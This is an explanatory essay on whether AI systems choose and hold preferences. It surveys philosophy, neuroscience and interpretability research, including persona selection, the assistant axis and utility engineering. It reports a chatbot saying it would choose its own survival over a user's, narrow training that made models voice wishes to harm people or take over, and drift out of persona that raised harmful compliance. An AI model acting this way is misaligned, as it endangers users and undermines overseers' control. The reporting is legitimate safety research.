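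McCarthy proposed a test of this kind for apes. An ape moves a lever left or right to knock a prize off a shelf. The prize bounces past six baffles, each set one of two ways (64 combinations in all), and ends up with either the ape or a rival. If an ape practises on 32 combinations and then gets the other 32 right without further trial and error, it is reasonable to conclude that the ape predicts where the prize will go. An ape that guessed would get all 32 right about once in 4.3 billion attempts. The experimenter would also have to rule out shortcuts, because an ape could ignore the first five baffles if the last one always determined who got the prize.

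Several findings would count against saying that a language model with tools chooses on a given task. Its actions might stay the same when somebody changes its goal or the facts it has read. They might vary with things irrelevant to that goal, such as the order of the options. Or a short rule about the input might predict them just as well. An interpreter can always defend the claim that the model chooses by adding a desire, such as a fondness for flights at the top of a list, but each addition makes the explanation longer and reduces its advantage over a mechanical one. A model could also count as choosing when it repairs software but not when it books flights. This is a problem only if a system must be a chooser in everything or in nothing, and McCarthy and List both treat such capacities as matters of degree.

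The two tic-tac-toe programs make the same move in every position, so no experiment on their behaviour could tell them apart. A strict interpretationist has to say that both choose or neither does. McCarthy thought that only the program that looks ahead had free will, but he had to examine their internal workings to know which one that was.

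## The view that choosing takes the right inner states

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a much bigger look-up table than one for tic-tac-toe. It holds a sensible reply to anything a person might say at any point in an hour's conversation. A program that only looked up its replies in this table would talk as well as a person, but it seems wrong to say that it thinks, because the people who filled in the table did the thinking. (The table would be far too large to build.)

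If Block is right, we have to look inside a system to find out whether it thinks, and the same may be true of choosing. Philosophers who accept this look for inner states that cause behaviour in the right way, but they disagree about which states those are.

### Fred Dretske's sniffer dog

In "Machines and the Mental", a 1985 lecture, the philosopher Fred Dretske described a police dog trained to wag its tail when it smells marijuana in a suitcase. The tail moves because of a brain state that occurs only when marijuana is near. An officer who sees the wagging comes to believe that the suitcase contains marijuana, but Dretske denied that the dog believes this. The brain state means that marijuana is present, much as smoke means fire. Dretske's reason for his denial, quoted in Beckermann's *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, was that "it isn't the fact that it means this that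 explains the tail movement".

Dretske later gave the example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would break even if they had none, as *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains. He thought that computers work in a similar way. A symbol in a cleaning robot's memory may stand for a dirty study, but the robot's circuits respond only to voltages. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) held that symbols are information only if they have some relevance for the thing that manipulates them.

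Neurons respond only to chemistry and voltages too, so Dretske had to explain how meaning could make a difference to anyone. His answer was learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates his conditions with a bird that learns to eat red pellets:

1. The bird's visual system has a state that occurs when red pellets are in view.
2. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
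3. It learns this partly because the state goes with red pellets, which taste good.

The state now causes pecking because of what it indicates, and Dretske was willing to call it a belief.

The police dog had also learned its trick, so it is odd that the lecture grouped it with machines. Beckermann makes a similar complaint about a dog called Hasso, who has learned that a bell means food in the kitchen. His owner then starts ringing the bell when it rains instead, so the bell now means rain, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen. Beckermann concludes that Hasso acts on what he associates with the bell, and that its actual meaning has no effect on him. On Dretske's later theory, the ringing triggers the run, but Hasso is disposed to run at that sound only because it used to mean food. This answers the objection, but it also means that whether an animal acts on a belief depends on the animal's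 past.

A thermostat fails Dretske's test because it never learned anything; an engineer who knew that its sensor tracked the temperature connected it to the heating. *Machine Intentions* sets out a related argument that a machine built to a design has at most agency derived from its designer's, even if it sometimes surprises the designer. By 1993 Dretske thought that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because intelligence has to be learned and nothing artificial is a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's 1988 book had mentioned networks that learn.

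The requirement of learning is open to doubt. Dennett asked why evolution or an engineer could not set up the connection just as well. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) suggests that engineers could load a machine with states that represent nothing at first but are bound to acquire a meaning that affects what the machine does. Butlin grants Dretske the requirement without fully defending it, and notes that without it thermostats would count as agents. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, would count as one too.

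### Wanting as a source of reward

Choosing takes preferences as well as beliefs. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder argues in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) that a desire usually moves a person to act, makes getting the desired thing pleasant, and makes getting it a reward from which the person learns. Many philosophers had treated the tendency to move a person to act as essential to desire, but Schroeder argues that the essential feature is reward. On his theory, someone wants something to be the case for its own sake if representing it as the case tends to produce a reward signal, which then shapes later behaviour. In people, he identifies this signal with the release of dopamine in certain parts of the brain.

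This explains how a person can want something she can do nothing about, such as good weather for a friend's wedding. It also implies, awkwardly, that aliens who had crossed the galaxy to find us would not have wanted to find us if they didn't learn by reward.

The cleaning robot that learned to start in the kitchen seems to meet Schroeder's condition, at least in a rudimentary way. Its dirt sensor registers how much dirt it has collected, and the learning rule uses that reading. So it wants to collect dirt, and starting in the kitchen is only a means. If the robot had no dirt sensor and its owner rated each round by pressing a button, it would still learn from reward. But nothing inside it would represent the clean floor that earned the reward, so it would be hard to say it wanted a clean floor. Language models are often in a similar position during training, because their scores come from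 human raters or a separate program.

### Acting now for the sake of later

Butlin thinks that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by adjusting itself when given the correct labels. It developed patterns of activity that correlate with pictures of pandas, and these patterns cause it to answer "panda" because of that correlation. It therefore meets all three conditions, but like a heart, it has a function without pursuing a goal or being an agent.

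What AlexNet lacks, according to Butlin, is any way to learn that one output is worth producing for the sake of what it makes possible. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an action usually changes the situation the system faces next, and the system learns to exploit this. Suppose a robot in the hall can clean there for 4 points, or drive down a spotless corridor for nothing and then clean a kitchen worth 10. A typical learning rule would come to value the drive at its immediate reward plus, say, 90% of what the robot can expect afterwards:

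0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

The robot comes to prefer the corridor, although driving down it earns no points. Butlin counts a system as an agent if it has learned to act in this way, and he thinks all agents, and only agents, have goals.

The robot that only learned whether to start in the hall or the kitchen does not meet this standard. Each of its rounds began in the same situation whatever it had done before, and Butlin denies that systems for such problems are generally agents. He also excludes programs that plan with a model of the world supplied by a programmer. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead takes the essence of agency to be the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. The planner with the engineer's cost function might have this ability without having learned anything, while a robot that had learned only which actions are rewarded might lack it.

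Butlin prefers to look at a system's history because its reasoning when it acts can be a poor guide. A network that plays video games may do as little reasoning before each move as AlexNet does before labelling a picture, but it makes the move because similar moves led to higher scores. Butlin (2023) later argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems that also use a model of their surroundings to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons.

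The emphasis on history has a strange result. If engineers recorded everything a reinforcement learner does and trained a second system to behave identically, Butlin would deny that the copy is an agent, because its own training never took account of what its actions led to. This might matter for real robots such as those run by the model π0.7, which learned partly from recordings of an earlier model trained by reinforcement. If π0.7 merely imitated those recordings, it would inherit the earlier model's skill at folding shirts without its goals. A customer could not tell the difference, and someone who thinks that choice depends on what a system can do now has good reason to reject Butlin's verdict.

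### A language model after training

Developers usually freeze a language model's parameters before releasing it. The released model can use what it reads in a conversation, but it no longer learns from reward. The theories differ on whether this affects the model's ability to choose.

Dretske's conditions allow a language model to choose, since they concern how the connection between inner states and behavior arose. The model's inner states cause its words because of correlations it met in training. But most of those correlations were with text. A state correlated with talk of marijuana has a different history from one correlated with the smell, and it isn't clear whether the model's state means the drug or only talk about it.

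Taken literally, Schroeder's theory implies that the released model has no desires, because representing something no longer produces a reward signal in it. This seems too strict. If a woman lost the ability to learn from reward overnight, we would still expect her to want breakfast. Schroeder could answer that she would eat from habit rather than desire, which would be hard to disprove.

Butlin holds that a system remains an agent after it stops learning, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. He excludes foundation models, meaning language models trained only to predict text, because their predictions during training did not affect what they had to predict next. Further training by reinforcement changes this, because the model's first words become part of the text it continues from and the score covers the whole answer. The model can therefore learn to begin in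 a way that leads to a good ending. The case is clearer for a model trained to repair software, since its changes to the files determine which error messages it reads next. By Butlin's standard, such a model seems to have goals even after training ends.

### Agency by degrees

Like Crook, Dung rates agency on separate dimensions, and *Understanding Artificial Agency* uses five. The table applies them to a cleaning robot that has learned to take the corridor and to a chatbot without tools. The verdicts on the chatbot mostly follow Dung's remarks about language models, while those on the robot come from applying his definitions.

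| Dimension | What it takes | Cleaning robot | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directedness | seeking certain outcomes in varied circumstances | yes | yes, in a thin sense |
| Autonomy | starting by itself and learning about the world | partly | starts only when prompted |
| Efficacy | affecting the world without someone else's help | yes | no |
| Planning | having learned to do one thing for the sake of a later one | a little | some, if trained by reinforcement |
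| Intentionality | having beliefs and reflecting on one's reasons | no | open to dispute |

Dung treats preferences as part of the first dimension and defines them in an undemanding, Dennett-style way, so even bacteria have some. A system scores higher if it represents how good an outcome is separately from how to bring it about. The corridor robot does not do this if it has only learned which actions are rewarded, whereas a woman who likes bright rooms can apply that preference to a flat she has never seen. Intentionality is much more demanding. Dung suggests that a system has it if it has beliefs and can consider its reasons as reasons, and endorse or revise them.

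Efficacy shows why a single score would not be enough. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, scores low on efficacy but is plainly still an agent. Chatbots also score low, but a developer can quickly raise their score by giving them tools.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that some AI systems already have beliefs and desires. Their main example is the language agent, a program that stores observations and plans as text and uses a language model to work out what to do next. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues placed 25 such agents in a simulated town. They gave one agent, a café owner called Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. Isabella invited other agents, the news spread, and five of the twelve invited turned up.

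Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that Isabella had a desire under more than one theory of desire. If a desire is a disposition to bring something about, Isabella had one because she was disposed to bring about a party. If a desire is an inner representation that combines with beliefs to produce action, the stored sentence about the party was one.

The researchers wrote Isabella's desire into a file, but its wording should still affect what she does. Replacing "party" with "book club" should change the invitations and the preparations, whereas renaming the list that programmers label "desires" in a belief-desire-intention program changes nothing. A good test would be to reword the sentence in Isabella's file without changing its meaning. If "a party" and "an evening of music and food with the neighbours" led to much the same plans, the meaning of the sentence would partly explain those plans,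 roughly as Dretske required.

### Patients who reason well and choose badly

None of these theories requires a chooser to feel anything. The best-known evidence that feeling matters comes from people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, just above the eyes. The neurologist Antonio Damasio describes one of them, Elliot, in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Surgeons had removed a brain tumour along with the frontal tissue it had damaged. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, but he lost his job and later lost his savings in an unwise business venture. In the laboratory, he could think of many ways to handle a social problem and predict their results, but he said he still wouldn't know what to do. Damasio noticed that Elliot talked about the collapse of his life without distress.

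Another patient had to choose between two dates for his next appointment. He spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each, including other engagements and the likely weather. Damasio then told him to come on the second date, and he agreed at once.

Damasio argues that people learn from experience to react emotionally to options, partly through changes in the body. These reactions make a bad option feel bad before a person has finished reasoning about it. Without them, the options seem much alike, and the person can keep reasoning without reaching a decision.

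Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested this in 1994 with a gambling task. Players draw 100 cards from four decks, without knowing how many draws they will get. Every card wins play money, but some also carry a penalty. For every ten cards, the totals are:

- each of two decks with high wins: 10 × 100 − 1,250 = a loss of 250 dollars
- each of two decks with low wins: 10 × 50 − 250 = a gain of 250 dollars

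Healthy players tried all the decks and gradually moved to the ones with smaller wins. The patients kept going back to the decks that lost them money. In another experiment in 1997, ten healthy players began to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck, and they started to avoid those decks before they could explain why. The six patients showed no such reaction before drawing. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose badly.

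Later studies weakened this interpretation. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) asked healthy players more detailed questions and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they preferred them, so they didn't need an unconscious signal from the body. Patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease that disrupts sweating and other automatic bodily responses, could also do the task. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) pointed out that the bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players have to unlearn a first impression. When Fellows and Farah moved the losses earlier, patients with damage to this region did as well as healthy people.

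So the gambling task may mainly measure how well people change their minds, and it does not show that good choices depend on bodily feelings. But there is other evidence that the damage affects preference itself. In 2007 Fellows and Farah asked people which of two things they liked better, from sets such as foods or colours, a task with no risks to assess and nothing to unlearn. Patients with damage to the lower middle frontal region contradicted themselves more often than healthy people did, for example by showing preference cycles, but patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes did not.

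Elliot's case is a reason not to judge a machine's ability to choose by how well it lists pros and cons, which a language model can do easily. But Elliot was fully conscious, so his case cannot show that choosing requires consciousness. It suggests that choosing well requires something that ranks the options and ends deliberation, and in people emotion seems to help with this.

### Valuing without feeling

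The cleaning robot's planner would never spend half an hour choosing between two dates, because it takes the plan with the best score. If emotion matters to choice only because it ranks options, a number could rank them instead. A richer substitute for emotion, which can also be described without mentioning feeling, would be a learned state that registers how good an outcome is, responds to new information and guides many different actions.

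Some human evidence supports this. In 2005 Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julie Wilbarger showed thirsty people pictures of happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. Those who had seen happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink, but they did not report feeling any better. The faces seem to have changed how much they valued the drink without changing how they felt. But people may not notice faint feelings, and the effects of pictures shown this briefly have often been hard to replicate.

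The philosopher David Chalmers imagines beings he calls Vulcans, who see and think consciously but feel no pleasure, pain or emotion. They could still pursue goals, such as understanding the universe. If Vulcans are possible, then preferring one thing to another does not require feeling good or bad about it. But Vulcans are still conscious, so it would take a further argument to show that a machine with no experiences at all could have preferences. Dung assumes that agency doesn't require consciousness and admits that this is controversial. One practical reason for the assumption is that it lets researchers study what a system does for reasons without first solving the problem of consciousness.

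Someone who thinks preference requires feeling will say that the number merely controls the robot and that, as in the biological argument, no outcome is better or worse *for* the robot. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) say something similar about chatbots. They think chatbots lack consciousness and affect (feeling and emotion), and so only simulate supportiveness. They still credit even a smart robot vacuum with a little agency, and they leave open whether artificial agents would need consciousness and emotion to solve problems as generally as people do.

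This objection is strongest against a bare cost function. It is weaker against a system whose evaluations shape what it attends to, what it learns and when it gives up, because we would say that an animal like that cared about the outcome. Perhaps "preference" covers both a state that ranks outcomes and guides action, which machines can have, and a state in which an outcome matters to someone, which may require experience. Butlin draws a similar distinction in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, where he asks what it takes, apart from consciousness, for an experience to feel good or bad. He starts from the idea that such experiences represent things as good or bad, to be obtained or avoided. Researchers have found evaluative representations inside language models, but this doesn't show that the models feel anything.

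### What people say about robots that feel

Ordinary people seem to think that feeling matters to free will. In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?* (2020), Eddy Nahmias, Corey Allen and Bradley Loveall asked people to read about humanoid robots that behave much as humans do, then judge whether the robots had free will, were responsible for their actions, and could reason, have sensations and feel emotions. Participants who attributed conscious feelings to the robots, especially emotions, were more willing to attribute free will to them. Nahmias and his colleagues suggest that people think a free agent must be able to care about what it does, and that nothing can care without feeling.

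This fits the finding by Vonasch, Baumeister and Mele that people attribute less free will to an agent they think is less able to decide consciously. But a link between two judgements doesn't show which one leads to the other. Someone may credit a robot with both free will and emotions because they already regard it as a person.

Such experiments show what people count as free will, and they can show that a philosopher is wrong to claim that everyone shares her intuitions, but they can't show whether a robot feels. The participants knew about the robot's inner life only from a description, and people might more readily attribute emotions to a robot built with a sad face and a trembling voice than to one that had emotions but couldn't show them. Even if a large majority agreed that caring requires feeling, that wouldn't settle whether it does. They might believe it because every creature they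 have known to care about anything could also feel.

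## The view that language models play characters who choose

The same language model wrote the parts of Isabella, the café owner who planned the party, and the guests who stayed away. So even if Isabella wanted the party, it would be strange to say that the model wanted it too.

Some writers think every chatbot resembles Isabella in this respect. They hold that a language model plays characters, and that when a chatbot says it prefers flat A, the preference belongs to the character, if it belongs to anyone.

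### A performer with no tastes of its own

The writer janus argued in 2022 that language models play characters who choose, and Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed the idea in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They start from the base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained further as an assistant. Novels, interviews and web forums contain people who want different things, so a model that continues such text well must be able to write as any of them. To make a chatbot, a developer can put a short introduction before the user's first message, describing a conversation with a helpful and knowledgeable assistant. The model then writes the kind of thing such an assistant would say. If the introduction described a retired sea captain who hates cities, the same model might well recommend a different flat.

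Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the model has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own. They give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which reportedly told a user in 2023 that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would "probably choose my own". The training text contains many human characters who want to live and many fictional computers that attack people to protect themselves, so a model can produce that sentence without any wish to survive. Shanahan and colleagues also argue that users who coax threats out of a chatbot have got the model to play a different character, although some of these users think they have reached the real model beneath the polite one.

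The comparison with acting isn't exact. An actor who plays a miser may be generous offstage, but on this view the model has no preferences of its own apart from the character's. An actor also knows his role before the play starts. Shanahan and colleagues think the model is more like a performer in improvised theatre, because it starts with a range of characters that fit the text so far and narrows that range as the conversation goes on.

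### Twenty questions

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, and learns from its answers that the object isn't alive, fits in one hand and belongs in a kitchen. The user gives up, and the chatbot says it was thinking of a corkscrew. The user then regenerates that reply, and this time the chatbot says it was thinking of a teaspoon.

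Both objects fit all the answers, but if the chatbot had settled on a corkscrew at the start, it would have named it both times. Shanahan and colleagues infer that the chatbot never settled on anything and only kept each new answer consistent with the earlier ones. They think the same is true of the character it plays. A preference could also be unsettled like this, if the chatbot recommends flat A and then, when the user regenerates the reply, flat B.

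For preferences, this separates models from people less sharply than it seems to, because people may also construct their preferences only when somebody asks, as the experiments with bets suggested. A model can also commit itself early. Shanahan and colleagues point out that it could record the object in notes hidden from the user, and many current models do write out their reasoning before they reply. If the model wrote "corkscrew" in its notes and they stayed in the text it continues, it would presumably name the corkscrew every time.

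Regenerating a reply is still a useful way to test whether something favoured that answer before the reply began. Shanahan and colleagues expect the replies to vary widely when a model is making something up, and hardly at all when it is playing someone who sincerely believes a falsehood. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot picked flat A in 98 of 100 replies, something must have favoured flat A beforehand.

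### What "it" refers to

The chooser might be the trained weights (the model's parameters, which many computers hold in identical copies) or a single running conversation, instead of the character. Shanahan and colleagues noticed that a chatbot playing a character who wants to survive would face a similar question about what to protect. It might try to protect the servers, the process that runs all its current conversations, or only the conversation it was having.

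In a 2025 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers considers what we talk to when we talk to a language model. His candidates include the model, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance that can move between machines, and the thread of one conversation. According to *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Lehigh University's notice for one of his lectures, he thinks we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, and that these have at least "quasi-desires". Roughly, something has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as if it had the desire, whether or not it has a mind. Chalmers draws a parallel with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have an operation that separates their memories of work from their memories of home. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers mostly discusses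 mechanics and leaves out experience.

Another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, thinks that even a single conversation has no lasting participant on the chatbot's side. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, quote his argument that a data centre in Vancouver might process one step of a conversation and one in Virginia the next, with only the written record to connect them. They reply that Birch is looking for the character inside the model, when it exists in the exchange between model and user. If the text carries the character's plans from one reply to the next, it doesn't matter which computer continues it. (An online shopping basket keeps its contents in much the same way.)

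The choice of candidate affects what we can say about a chatbot. Suppose a user asks one on Monday whether it would rather help with a poem or a spreadsheet, and it picks the poem. On Tuesday, in a new conversation with no access to the first, it picks the spreadsheet. Whether it changed its mind depends on what "it" is:

- **The weights:** No. They were identical on both days, and they made both answers possible.
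- **The conversation:** No, because there were two choosers and each of them answered once.
- **The persona:** Perhaps, since the same character gave both answers. But nothing that happened on Monday led to Tuesday's answer, so this is more like a novelist who gives the heroine blue eyes in one chapter and brown eyes in another.

Suppose the user had mentioned on Monday that the spreadsheet was for a food bank, and the chatbot had then switched to it. The chooser tied to that conversation would have changed its mind for a reason, although the weights would have stayed the same. If the developer gives the chatbot a memory that lasts between conversations, Tuesday's answer can depend on Monday's, and the second and third candidates become harder to tell apart.

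Chalmers's answer therefore works for changes of mind, but less well for lasting preferences, such as a reluctance to help with weapons that appears in millions of separate conversations. It is more natural to attribute such preferences to the persona, provided the persona is stable.

### One role above the others

Almost everyone who talks to a language model talks to one that developers have trained beyond the base model to present one character by default. A model that always plays the same character might be said to have that character's preferences. Shanahan and colleagues admitted that their argument applied to base models, and that further training might start to break down the distinction between a model and its characters.

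In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) accept that there is a stable default but still think of it as a character. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On their account, a model first learns to portray many characters, and further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. It makes sense to ask what the Assistant wants, as we might ask about someone in a story, even if it is a mistake to ask what the model wants.

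Marks and colleagues' best evidence is that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior elsewhere. A model trained to put security flaws into code may start to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, although the code examples contain nothing like that. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips flaws into other people's software is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like such a person. This doesn't happen if the users in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, because a helpful assistant would write it too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang et al. (2026) examined the internal activity of models that had become misaligned in this way and found patterns that they call "misaligned persona" features. Training such a model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to correct its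 behavior. The default persona thus seems fairly easy to change, for better or worse.

Other evidence is anecdotal. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. It is hard to see why anyone would train a model to say this, but a model that bases the Assistant on human characters might well say it.

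Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant makes all the choices. At one extreme, the model would have alien goals of its own and use the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it would resemble a simulation engine with no goals, and any apparent pursuit of a goal would come from the Assistant. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between characters to keep users talking, even though none of the characters has that aim.

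One of their experiments tests the idea of a neutral engine. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin to decide the model's task. Heads means an easy probability problem about dice, and tails means working out how best to poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with various tasks, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task, while the base model it was made from typically gave each outcome about an even chance.

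The Assistant's preferences should not affect a coin that somebody else is flipping. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model itself may have acquired these preferences, or that the Assistant's traits may affect other text the model writes. On either explanation, the trained model is no longer a neutral performer that would write "tails" as readily as "heads".

### Measuring how far a model is from its usual self

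In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly three openly available models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) hold to the default persona. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a leviathan. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five versions of the instructions, which gave 1,200 replies. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over the replies in which it took on the role, which gave each role a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. They then looked for the direction in which the roles differed most.

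This direction was much the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Ghosts and bards were at one end, consultants and reviewers were at the other, and the default persona was almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues define the "assistant axis" as the direction from the average role to the default persona. Pushing a model's activity along this axis changed which character answered. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and then asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, but when pushed away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

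Ordinary conversation can have a milder effect of the same kind. Other AI models played the users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns each. The three models stayed near the assistant end while they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it when users talked about emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, and the model's previous position mattered less. Shanahan's comparison to an improviser still fits in this respect.

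The further a model had drifted from the assistant end, the more often it complied with a harmful request in its next reply, although the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52) and the role mattered too. Models playing angels and demons were about equally far from the default, but those playing demons gave more harmful answers. When Lu and colleagues kept the activity in Qwen and Llama from falling below a typical assistant level, harmful replies to role-based prompts dropped by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. They conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the persona. These three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the newest assistants may drift less.

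The objection from further training is therefore about half right. Trained models do have a default character with fairly predictable preferences, but users can unintentionally move at least some models out of that character.

### When the play has real props

Shanahan and colleagues saw that tool use poses a problem for their view. If a chatbot playing a swindler persuades someone to send real money to a real bank account, the victim loses the money even if the chatbot was only playing a role. They concede that the difference between acting for oneself and playing someone who does so then starts to look "a little moot".

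An actor who stabs Polonius on stage hurts nobody, but an assistant that plays a travel agent books a real flight. It may also play the part all day, for every customer. When an actor plays a miser, we say the greed isn't his own because we can see him behave differently offstage. We can't make that comparison with an assistant that never leaves its role.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless and has meaning only within a fiction. This is harder to believe when the chatbot makes a booking that is charged to a credit card than when it talks about the weather. But real effects do not prove real preferences, since a thermostat heats a room without wanting it warm. Somebody who agrees with Mallory can still say that the booking is real and that nobody on the chatbot's side wanted it.

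Keeling and Street have a better argument for the character, because it concerns explanation rather than effects. They imagine two friends playing *Dungeons & Dragons*, one as a ruthless queen and the other as her bard. Knowing that the queen hates interruptions helps us predict the game. Yet she has no mind of her own, because the players' minds explain everything that hers would, and also why she falls silent when the pizza arrives. Keeling and Street argue that no other mind explains a chatbot's replies in this way. The user isn't making up both sides of the conversation, and Keeling and Street reject the idea that a mind in the model is pretending to be the character. They conclude that the best explanation of the replies refers to what the character believes and wants. On Dennett's theory, that is enough for the character to have beliefs and desires, though Keeling and Street do not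 try to prove the theory.

The role-play view is therefore mainly about who the chooser would be, and it doesn't show that nobody chooses. Someone who follows Dennett can accept it and say that the character chose the flight. Searle would answer that a character in a chat window chooses no more than Hamlet does. In practice, the travel agent's customer can rely on a human agent to keep looking for cheap flights partly because the same person will be there at the end of the call. She can be less sure that a chatbot will stay the same character, especially if she starts to talk about something personal, such as her divorce.

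## Whether models' preferences are consistent

A chatbot's preferences may or may not be consistent with one another, whether they belong to the model or to a character it plays. A letting agent can do little for a client who prefers flat A to B, B to C and C to A, and a chatbot with circular preferences like these would be hard to rely on. Researchers look for such inconsistencies mostly by asking a model thousands of short questions and comparing the answers.

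### From answers to utilities

In a forced-choice test, the prompt describes two outcomes, labelled A and B, and the model must reply with one letter, so it can't answer that it has no preference. Researchers ask each question several times in both orders, because the model picks its words partly at random and may favour whichever option comes first. If the model chooses "you receive a kayak" over "you receive a horse" in 16 of 20 answers, they record an 80% preference for the kayak.

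They then look for a set of utilities, one per outcome, that reproduces these percentages. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the chance that the model picks X over Y:

P(X over Y) = e^u(X) / (e^u(X) + e^u(Y))

This is the softmax with only two options, so a utility gap of 1 gives 73%, as it did when a model recommended flat A. Chess players use the same formula on a different scale, the Elo rating, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

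P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

If X is 600 points above Y, the power is 10^(−1.5), or about 0.032, so the model should pick X with probability 1 / 1.032, or about 97%.

A computer fits the utilities by starting from arbitrary numbers and adjusting them until the predicted percentages are as close as possible to the observed ones. The fit can fail because each outcome must keep the same utility in every comparison. Without that requirement, an interpreter could find utilities for any behaviour by treating "A when the alternative is B" as a separate option. Researchers also hold back some comparisons and check whether the fitted utilities predict them.

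A second check is whether a model's preferences form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three outcomes make three pairs, and each pair can go either way, so there are eight possible patterns, two of which are cycles. A model that chose at random would therefore produce cycles in a quarter of triples on average. A model can also avoid cycles without comparing the outcomes themselves, for example by always preferring the longer description.

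### Five hundred outcomes

The best-known claim that models have consistent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They presented 23 language models (18 open and 5 proprietary) with 500 outcomes, including receiving $10, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth.

Comparing every outcome with every other would have taken 124,750 pairs. By default Mazeika and colleagues used 2*N* log₂ *N* pairs for *N* outcomes, which comes to about 9,000, and asked about each pair 20 times. They concentrated on pairs whose utilities looked close and on outcomes that had come up less often. Instead of Bradley-Terry they fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

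P(X over Y) = Φ( (μ(X) − μ(Y)) / √(σ²(X) + σ²(Y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If X averages 1, Y averages 0 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should pick X about 84% of the time. Each outcome has its own variance, so a model can be steadier about some outcomes than others.

Utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices correctly predicted which outcome it would prefer in 92.0% of the pairs left out of the fitting. The same procedure was right 50.3% of the time for a program that answered at random. On average, GPT-4o chose its favoured outcome in a pair 90.3% of the time, against 58.7% for the random program. (The random program's figure is above 50% because 20 random answers seldom split evenly.) In the largest models, the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, was below 1%.

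Mazeika and colleagues' main claim is that this coherence rises with scale. Across the models, the accuracy of the fitted utilities had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. More capable models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. For example, the utility they gave a 50% chance of $100 was closer to halfway between their utilities for $100 and for nothing. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models chose as their fitted utilities predicted just over 60% of the time. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could also predict their preferences, and were more accurate for larger models. The researchers conclude that value systems have already emerged in these models.

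The trend looks solid for those models, and cycles also become rarer with capability when models must carry out their choices. But more capable models may be more consistent partly because they understand the questions better. A very small model that doesn't know how a rise in interest rates affects people will answer almost at random when asked whether it would prefer one, whatever it might want if it understood the question.

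The fitted utilities also produced the paper's most startling result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get such rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of *N* lives in each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

If two countries have the same *a* and the first has a *b* that is higher by *d*, one life in the first is worth e^(d/a) lives in the second. With an *a* of 0.3, a gap of 0.69 gives a ratio of ten to one, on a scale where utilities run from about −3 to 3. Because the ratio grows exponentially with the gap, a modest difference in the answers can produce a very large exchange rate, so the exact ratio is less reliable than its direction.

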